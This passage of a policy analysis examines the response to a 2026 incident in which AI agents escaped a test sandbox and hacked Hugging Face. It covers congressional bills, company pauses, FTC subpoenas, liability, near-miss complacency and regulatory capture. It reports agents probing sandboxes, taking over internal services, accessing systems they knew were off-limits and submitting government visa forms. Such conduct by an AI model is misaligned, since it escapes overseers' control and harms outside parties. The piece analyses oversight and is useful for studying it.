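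For AI agents, the equivalent of miles would be runs or hours of work. Anthropic published such a figure for its old tests, and the rate works out to about two incidents per 100,000 runs. OpenAI withheld some figures on the scale of its tests. The state laws don't require this number in an incident report, although a company could easily supply it.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill came from a broader draft they had already released (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Washington Examiner). It cut the time developers have to report an incident from 15 days in that draft to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

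The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's four kinds of incident but doesn't require a death or injury when someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. On a plain reading, the July attack would have been reportable. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it kept control as long as it could switch the agents off.

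Reports would go to the Department of Commerce, and state attorneys general could also request them. Each day of delay would be a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If the Medicare case had qualified, OpenAI would have been 7 to 37 days late and could have faced a maximum penalty of $7 million to $37 million. Even then, the bill would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

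According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Trahan was rewriting the bill by 1 December and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. It would probably override California's requirement of a death or injury, but states could still require developers to notify victims.

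Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford announced a bipartisan transparency bill on 24 September. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The commission mainly works on consumer protection and competition, so it would have more experience of suing companies than of handling technical failures.

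Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as early and private. It would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Registered outside evaluators would also have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, which could help when a developer is slow to recognise a problem. The draft would override some state laws on incident reporting, which could strengthen or weaken the rules depending on how it defines a major incident.

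Two other proposals would fill gaps in these bills. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to promptly report failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over agents. Representative Deborah Ross's bill would support voluntary reporting of AI flaws, the closest Congress has come to aviation's system for reporting near misses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both. The firm expects the new Democratic majorities to push for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government.

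Congress could spare companies duplicate paperwork without overriding the state laws. California and New York can each designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer that follows it also satisfies the state's duty. New York would still get a copy of every report at the same time as the federal authorities.

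## What did companies and governments do after the incident?

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Laws take time to pass, so judging fairly whether incidents change institutions also requires looking at what companies and agencies did. In the four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, they did a good deal, but outsiders can't enforce most of it.

| Measure | Date | Author | Does it bind anyone? | Who checks? | Status by December |
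|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI | No | OpenAI | Over |
| Halt to external cyber tests and higher-risk training | Announced 31 August | Anthropic | No | Anthropic | Training pause lasted several weeks |
| Pause in training and internal use of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | No | OpenAI | Over |
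| Offline training and wider monitoring | In stages from August | OpenAI | No | OpenAI, with some outside evaluators | In force |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | OpenAI | No | OpenAI | Outsiders have tested a successor |
| White House Accord | 29 September | President Trump and six companies | No | Internal and external auditors | In force |
| Lawsuit over the attack | 29 September | A safety nonprofit | Only if it wins | A California court | OpenAI contests it |
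| Order to report and fix incidents | 9 October | White House task force | In name, with no stated penalty | The task force | Recommendations due in early 2027 |
| Subpoenas | Reported 15 October | Federal Trade Commission | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic | The commission and the courts | Inquiry open in October |
| Bills on shutdown powers and liability | From July | Members of Congress | Not yet | Nobody yet | Not passed |

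Only the subpoenas clearly compel anyone to do anything, and the inquiry behind them reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

### What the companies stopped

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could restart, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack.

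In the first training pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so the pause was narrower than headlines suggested. OpenAI held its largest planned run until 28 August, the restart date it later gave in *Path to Astra* (2026).

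OpenAI used the pause to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, and decided for itself when it had done enough. Fortune's account of the pause relied on the company's own statement. METR and Redwood Research had people at OpenAI until 11 August, but their job was to attack the monitoring system, not to check what was running.

OpenAI has also ended the September pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, which it began after the escape through a gap in DNS filtering. The Straits Times and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* both reported, from OpenAI's statement, that the company resumed training and internal use on 1 October. Before restarting, it fixed weaknesses that had let its own attacking agents reach the live internet. Neither report cites an outsider who confirmed that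 the pause happened or that the repairs were good enough to end it. Someone with access to the cluster's job records could check both fairly easily.

Some of the changes have outlasted the pauses. Frontier training still runs offline, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Before July, it had not monitored every training run that used tools. A permanent use of that much computing power is better evidence of institutional change than an 11-day pause in training.

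OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. This was probably the most encouraging response from any company, because a bad test result stopped a launch before any customer had the model. But the decision held back the product more than development, since by December the AI Security Institute had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

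Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The evidence again comes from the company. Its three break-ins had all occurred in evaluations run with an outside partner, so halting those evaluations directly addressed the known problem.

### Letters, a hearing and an accord

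The letters that House members and Republican attorneys general sent on 3 August were among the early official responses. Such letters don't order a company to do anything, though destroying evidence after receiving one could hurt the company's case in a later lawsuit. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, but that suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on young people and mental health, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. It therefore shouldn't count as a response to the attack, although Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* grouped it with other legal action over AI safety.

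The European Commission requested information. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for answering a formal request falsely or failing to answer it. EU lawmakers had set that date two years earlier.

A Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. Altman declined to attend. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the senators, "These are our warning shots." When one senator asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people can't clearly interpret, he replied, "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen a model reason partly in something other than English. Such reasoning matters for future investigations because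 the outside review of the July attack depended on reading what the agents had written as they worked.

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told the hearing that an attempt to break into the control network of a Mexican water utility, in which AI had picked out the target, failed because the utility had changed its default login details. He also said that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Most of the response has concentrated on the companies that build agents, but helping likely victims would reduce the harm from an attack, whoever was responsible.

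A day earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed the White House Accord with Trump. They agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and endorsed internal and external audits. The commitment is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at Hawley's hearing, said Congress could not rely on such promises alone.

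Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 9 October the task force told AI companies that they must disclose and fix security incidents, and described this as a national security obligation. Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026) reports that it named no penalty for refusing. Eight days later, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering, so it is unclear how mandatory the October order is. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due about 1 February 2027 if that period began on the day Trump created it.

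The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, went further. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It also plans to question senior executives under oath. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas could produce the staff messages that no outside evaluator has seen, including any about the decision on 27 June. But the public may never see those messages, and the FTC is asking whether the companies wronged consumers rather than why the agents got out.

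### Who pays when an agent breaks in?

Hawley proposed making AI companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. His plan would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. By November he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, were backing an AI Agent Accountability Act that would create new grounds to sue developers and operators over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring.

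Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that existing law already offers some routes, including negligence claims. But hacking laws often require proof of intent, which suits human defendants better than agents. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove fault, when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The standards would treat the July attack very differently:

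| Standard | What the victim must show | July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (existing law) | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | A plausible claim |
| Recklessness (Hawley's plan) | The developer knew of a serious risk and disregarded it | Depends largely on why staff let the June run continue |
| Strict liability (Ohm's cases) | The agent caused injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure | Probably outside it |

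FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable for any harm if their instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests lead to hacks. This standard would cover the attack more easily.

All these proposals are limited as responses to a warning shot because damages depend on the harm done. The harm in July was small, so even a successful claim might cost OpenAI little compared with its own decision to pause. A liability claim also usually requires a victim who is willing to sue. Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, and in September Nvidia announced an agreement to buy the company.

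Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, wanted "somebody" to sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST seeks no damages, only a court order that would bar OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's computers without permission and require changes to the company's development practices. That remedy suits an event that did little harm but revealed a danger. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

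LASST was not hacked, so it is suing under California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST claims that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. This argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet the requirement by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission.

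The second difficulty is that California's anti-hacking law covers people who knowingly enter a computer system without permission, and OpenAI's staff did not know that the agents were in Hugging Face's systems. Many of the agents, however, acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. A court would have to decide whether what an agent "knew" counts against its developer, with little precedent to guide it.

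### How much of this did the incident cause?

The clearest effects of the attack were OpenAI's emergency restrictions in July, the outside review, the August letters and the LASST lawsuit. Each concerned the attack directly and probably wouldn't have happened without it.

OpenAI attributes the first training pause to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the same two reasons for rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main set of safety rules. Astra alone might well have led to stricter controls, though probably not so quickly. The September pause and the shelved release were responses to later failures.

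The FTC inquiry started before the public knew about the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). If so, OpenAI's disclosure can't have prompted the inquiry, though the attack may have changed what the FTC requested in its subpoenas. The EU's new powers and California's SB 53 also predate July, as does the broader draft behind the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's agents, rather than OpenAI's, prompted the October reporting order. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) traced the order to Anthropic's disclosures about government systems. During tests, its agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them, and the agents did not compromise its systems. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) likewise reported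 that the visa case spurred the task force's first action. The case was trivial compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but it involved a government website.

The July attack may still have contributed indirectly to much of what followed. It led OpenAI to review its models' past activity, and Anthropic began searching its old tests after OpenAI's announcement. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The two companies' searches produced new disclosures through the autumn, which kept the subject in the news much longer than the espionage campaign of 2025 had. Without these disclosures, the attack might have faded as quickly as earlier ones. If this is right, the incident's largest effect was to make companies look at their own records.

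### The case against new rules

Opponents mostly point to China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said at the September hearing. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared the worry and described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Trump also sees the industry as vital to the American stock market, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

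Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly controls the internet and social media, would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who expects China to tolerate uncontrolled agents, but it doesn't fully answer Ernst, because a government can strictly control its agents and still build more capable ones as fast as possible.

The China argument is strongest against a long pause that binds only American companies. It is much weaker against liability for reckless design or a duty to tell victims, since neither requires a careful company to stop work. Controls do impose a burden, as the 20% monitoring overhead shows. But OpenAI paused for two weeks and still began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so brief pauses don't seem ruinous.

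Opponents could also object that Congress will write bad rules in a hurry, and one of the first bills supports this objection. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack began in a test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the bill might not apply to the attack that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this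 problem because its emergency orders could also suspend development and internal use.

### Congress after the election

In mid-September, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). But the window for Congress to pass anything before the November elections was already "essentially shut", Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

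Democrats then won both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Little of this should be attributed to the July attack, because the poll question combined AI with data centres, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the concerns raised in the campaign.

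The new Congress doesn't sit until January, so most work since the election has been preparation. Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ends, but it was still in committee late that month. Some incoming House committee chairs lobbied against a special AI panel that would take over part of their jurisdiction, and the Senate has not decided whether to create a new committee for AI. In early December there was still no clear agreement on what a final law should contain.

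The AI measure with the most visible support from both parties' leaders concerns chip sales to China. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both backed adding limits on these sales to the annual defence bill after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Fear of China speeds up rules on what AI companies can sell, while slowing those on their safety practices.

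Trump could also veto any safety bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill that Trump was willing to sign would be much easier to pass, and his task force's recommendations, due about a month after the new Congress meets, should give some idea of what it might include.

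## How does a response to a warning turn into complacency?

Until legislators pass something stronger, most of the response to the July attack consists of measures that companies can loosen whenever they like, and they could do so without anyone choosing to be careless. *Complacency* is the belief that a response has dealt with a danger when it has barely reduced it. People can become complacent by treating a lucky escape as proof that the safeguards work, by getting used to small breaches, or by mistaking a partial fix for a complete one. A highly visible measure can also reduce the pressure to work on a more effective one, and eventually people turn their attention elsewhere.

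### Why a lucky escape feels like a success

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the near-miss managers about as highly as the successful ones, and clearly higher than those whose missions had failed.

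In a second set of experiments, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to keep driving at the risk of damaging its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on the odds of failure but gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group leaned towards the riskier choice, and the danger felt smaller to them.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, extended the work to hurricanes, cruises in hurricane season and oil rigs in the path of a storm. They found that near misses often, but not always, led to complacency. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2015) reproduced in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, but tend to take more precautions when they see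 it as one that almost happened.

Some invented numbers show how much this difference can matter. Suppose a company thinks its sandbox is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects these results from each test:

| Result of a test | Strong sandbox | Weak sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays inside | 97% | 70% |
| The agent breaks a barrier but does no harm | 2% | 20% |
| The agent harms an outsider | 1% | 10% |

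An agent then breaks a barrier and does no harm. If staff record only "no harm", which has a 99% chance with a strong sandbox and a 90% chance with a weak one, the probability that the sandbox is weak falls from 50% to 90 ÷ (99 + 90), or about 48%. If they record the broken barrier, which has a 2% chance with a strong sandbox and a 20% chance with a weak one, the probability rises to 20 ÷ (2 + 20), or about 91%. The same event can therefore make a careful person slightly calmer or much more worried, depending on what staff record.

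The participants in these experiments made decisions about imaginary rovers and storms, with no colleagues waiting for a test to finish. The results show which way near misses tend to influence people's decisions, but they are a poor guide to how strong that influence would be inside an AI company.

### How NASA got used to a known fault

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber O-ring, which sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, had failed in cold weather and let hot gas escape.

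NASA had known for years that hot gas was eroding these rings. The design didn't allow for any erosion, but when engineers first found some, they decided the joint could tolerate it. After that, they treated further erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as expected. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, and Gwern saw it in reactions to Bing's Sydney.

According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, the warnings were easy to misread as they came in. Some were mixed, because a flight with erosion would be followed by several with little or none. Others were weak because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, hot gas got past the main ring and reached the backup. Engineers thought such cold was unlikely in Florida, so collecting better temperature data stayed a low priority. A year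 later they argued for delaying *Challenger* because of the cold, but had no test data to support their argument. By then the erosion had also become routine. In the month before the launch, NASA closed the joint's entry in its problem-reporting system.

Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, argues that people mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular story that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. On her account, everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, but senior officials relied on the project team's own analysis, so each level of review passed the same mistaken judgement up to the next. She calls this *structural secrecy*, meaning that an organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is even when nobody is concealing it.

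The history of accidents can't show how often normalisation ends in disaster, because investigators start from a disaster and look back for the faults people had tolerated. They seldom study organisations that tolerated similar faults without a disaster.

### What became of the reforms

NASA responded seriously to the *Challenger* disaster. The managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other jobs or retired early. NASA reviewed every item on its list of critical parts, set up a system to track anomalies, brought astronauts into management and created a safety office at headquarters.

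*Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing 81.9 seconds after launch. Foam had been coming off the fuel tank for years, and NASA treated it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA had normalised foam loss as it had O-ring damage. A large piece had hit a booster in October 2002, and NASA postponed the deadline for a fix until after *Columbia*'s flight. While *Columbia* was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, wrote about the argument for flying after the October strike: "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Her team still treated the new strike as no threat to the crew.

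The engineers also misused a model called Crater. NASA had validated it on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the first estimate for this piece was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the protective tiles. The engineers discounted the result, partly because the model had overestimated the damage from small fragments.

The reforms had decayed. NASA never gave the new safety office direct authority over safety staff across the agency, as the *Challenger* commission had recommended, and the local safety offices still got their money from the programmes they were meant to check. NASA hired more safety staff but later cut them again, as budgets shrank and the International Space Station brought new deadlines. Forgetting may have contributed to the decay, but Vaughan puts much of the blame on decisions by Congress and the White House, which NASA could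 not control.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the sheer number of reforms had also encouraged people to believe the system was safe. The psychologist Elke Weber has described a similar habit in individuals, the *single-action bias*, in which someone worried about a risk takes one step against it, feels better and is less likely to take another.

Success also contributed to complacency. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters without losing a crew. But its record up to *Columbia*, two losses in 113 flights, suggests a risk of about 1.8% per flight. At that rate, 87 safe flights in a row would happen by luck about 21% of the time.

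Vaughan points out that we can't see any accidents the reforms prevented, so they may have done more good than the loss of *Columbia* suggests. The investigation's agreement with her theory is not independent support for it, because she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two disasters, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The next shuttle to fly, in 2005, also shed a large piece of foam. This time NASA stopped flying and redesigned the part, according to BTW Media.

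### Did OpenAI become complacent?

OpenAI dates the first file that an agent left in Artifactory to 20 April 2026, 79 days before the escape of 8 July. By late June, agents had gone from leaving notes to holding administrator rights. This escalation closely resembles NASA's gradual slide into complacency, but NASA's engineers repeatedly examined the erosion and formally accepted it. OpenAI pieced together most of its sequence afterwards, so its staff could not have grown used to those breaches as they happened.

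The best candidate for normalisation is the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. Scanning a network is fairly ordinary in a hacking test, so the alert may have seemed unremarkable, much as damaged tiles did on a shuttle that needed new ones after every flight. This is partly a guess, because OpenAI hasn't explained the decision. Another possible explanation is that the on-call staff were stretched, since it was a Saturday.

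The restart of 7 July is a clearer example of mistaking a partial fix for a complete one. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the repair did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for another way out, and they found one within two days. The rebuilt service had refused three outside requests on 6 July, which anyone who noticed could have taken as proof that the repair worked.

A rival explanation is that staff lacked information. This is plausible for the leaders of the incident response, who apparently hadn't heard about the message board by early July, but not for the responders of 27 June, who had heard about it.

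It also doesn't fully explain the restart, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over Artifactory. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), argued that the company should have added enough monitoring to catch the next exploit, and called its failure to do so "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI did restrict what agents could request from the service, but the next escape went unnoticed for 11 days, which supports his complaint about monitoring.

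Structural secrecy fits the evidence better than either explanation alone. Some people had the facts but misjudged them, and seem for that reason not to have passed them on to their superiors. OpenAI notes that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, so it may have been unclear who should worry. Internal messages could show whether the responders were complacent, overworked or just wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, so investigators may eventually see the messages.

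### Why airlines kept learning

Decay into complacency isn't inevitable. Commercial aviation has kept learning from small failures for decades, and U.S. airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash.

Even airlines learn selectively. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American carriers between 1990 and 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). Airlines went on to have fewer accidents after an accident, whether their own or another company's, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of danger.

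The long safe period ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that helicopters and commercial planes had come very close to each other near that airport 85 times in just over three years. The data existed before the crash, but nobody had acted on the pattern.

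Three conditions probably helped airlines learn more reliably than NASA did:

| Condition | Airlines | Space shuttle | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, comparable events | Thousands of similar flights a day | 113 flights in 22 years | Tens of thousands of runs, but the models keep changing |
| Independent investigators | A permanent board with legal powers | Special commissions after disasters | Invited reviewers and no permanent board |
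| Slow technical change | Designs stay in service for decades | One basic design, but every flight was still experimental | New models within months |

AI companies have far more events to learn from than NASA had, but a lesson about one model may not apply to the next. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, for instance, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders far more often than older models had. Lessons about containment should last longer, because a shared service with a route to the internet is dangerous whichever model uses it. Companies can therefore copy aviation more easily for sandboxes than for model behaviour.

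The lack of permanent investigators is the easiest problem to fix, since it depends on law and money rather than the technology. The pace of change is much harder to alter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board doubted that launching spacecraft would become as routine as commercial flight in the lifetime of anyone reading its report. A company that releases a new model every few months should probably think of itself as closer to NASA than to an airline.

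### How to tell whether a response is decaying

A company can measure some of this decay. The simplest figures are how long it takes to notice a breach, how long it takes to act on an alert, and how soon the same kind of incident happens again. OpenAI's disclosures allow a rough comparison:

| Measure | Before the July reforms | 20 September escape |
|---|---|---|
| From reaching the internet to an alert | 11 days | Within 15 minutes |
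| From alert to shutdown | About 8 days (27 June to 5 July) | More than two hours |
| From the last repair to the next escape | 47 hours | 62 days |

All three figures improved, so OpenAI's response had not decayed by September, although the shutdown still took far longer than the company's 30-minute target. One later incident cannot establish a trend, and decay like NASA's takes years.

Another useful measure is the share of fixes that someone outside the repair team has verified. The METR and Redwood researchers who attacked OpenAI's monitoring in the summer had not checked OpenAI's repairs when they reported. Without such checks, nobody can tell whether a fix marked as complete has removed the vulnerability.

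Exceptions to safety rules could reveal complacency earlier than incidents do. OpenAI's August plan allows lower-risk research to fetch live web pages "only on a case-by-case basis". If OpenAI grants two exceptions one month and forty a year later, the offline rule is becoming a formality, even if nothing has escaped. NASA lowered the severity of its O-ring joint problem without fixing the cause, and a company could count how often its staff do the same with alerts. It should also check whether spending on monitoring keeps pace with the work being monitored, because NASA cut its safety staff while flying more often. A fall in OpenAI's monitoring overhead from its current 20% or so would need a good explanation.

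Who grants the exceptions also matters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted an independent engineering authority with sole power to waive technical standards and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own safety leaders, has a weaker role, since OpenAI describes it as making recommendations to its leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety less directly.

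Staff can game most of these numbers. If managers reward quick responses, people may close alerts too soon. Incident counts can also mislead, because a company that searches harder will find more incidents even as it becomes safer. The share of incidents that outsiders discover first is harder to manipulate. Hugging Face caught the July attack before OpenAI did, while OpenAI's monitoring caught the September escape. If outsiders start finding breaches first again, even if the other figures improve, the monitoring has probably fallen behind the models.

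## How can the response be captured by vested interests?

Safety measures can decay because people stop paying attention to them, but they can also be captured. *Capture* means steering a rule or an oversight body towards the interests of those it should restrain, or of another organised group. AI companies are unusually well placed to do this after an incident like the July attack, because they have the most at stake and know the most about what happened.

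### How to tell capture from lobbying

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to the economist George Stigler. His 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state's power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. In the early 1930s, for example, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler thought industries win such contests because a small group of producers organises more easily than a mass of poorly informed consumers.

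Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation*, and later researchers have demanded much better evidence than he did. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out three things that anyone who alleges capture should show:

1. What the public interest is, stated clearly enough that someone could prove the claim wrong.
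2. That policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. That the industry acted deliberately to bring this about, and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This test excludes a lot of ordinary politics. Suppose a developer asks a regulator to keep a software flaw confidential until a fix exists, and the regulator agrees. The developer benefits, but so does everyone who runs the software. If the developer then persuades the regulator to keep the report secret for two more years because it is embarrassing, capture becomes a plausible charge. A motive alone doesn't show capture, since nearly every company has a motive to weaken the rules it must follow.

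The first and third parts are hard to satisfy. Engstrom (2013) notes that any claim of capture depends on a difficult judgement about what policy would otherwise have been. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could look for the public interest in the statutes a legislature has passed. That helps when an agency ignores its own law, but it helps less with AI, where people still disagree about what the law should say.

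Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the compromised rule than with none, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or completely replacing the rule. They use the term *corrosive capture* for cases in which an industry gets rules loosened or left unenforced, whereas Stigler worried about rules that create barriers to competition.

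A weak rule can also be useful to an industry. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted. The White House Accord could serve the same purpose if companies cite it as a reason not to pass a binding law.

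### The routes in AI policy

One of the first systematic accounts of capture in AI came from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, and approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. These were the routes of influence the experts raised most often:

| Route | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
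|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence over academia | 10 | Funding laboratories and supplying computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding data, or sharing only flattering examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to engineers and well-known executives |
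| Influence over the media | 7 | Shaping the coverage that policymakers see |

The first full description of an incident tends to define the problem, so whoever provides it has a lot of influence over the response. OpenAI called the July attack an "outlier scenario". A legislator who accepts that description may write a rule for rare combinations of circumstances without addressing the training that taught agents to probe their sandboxes.

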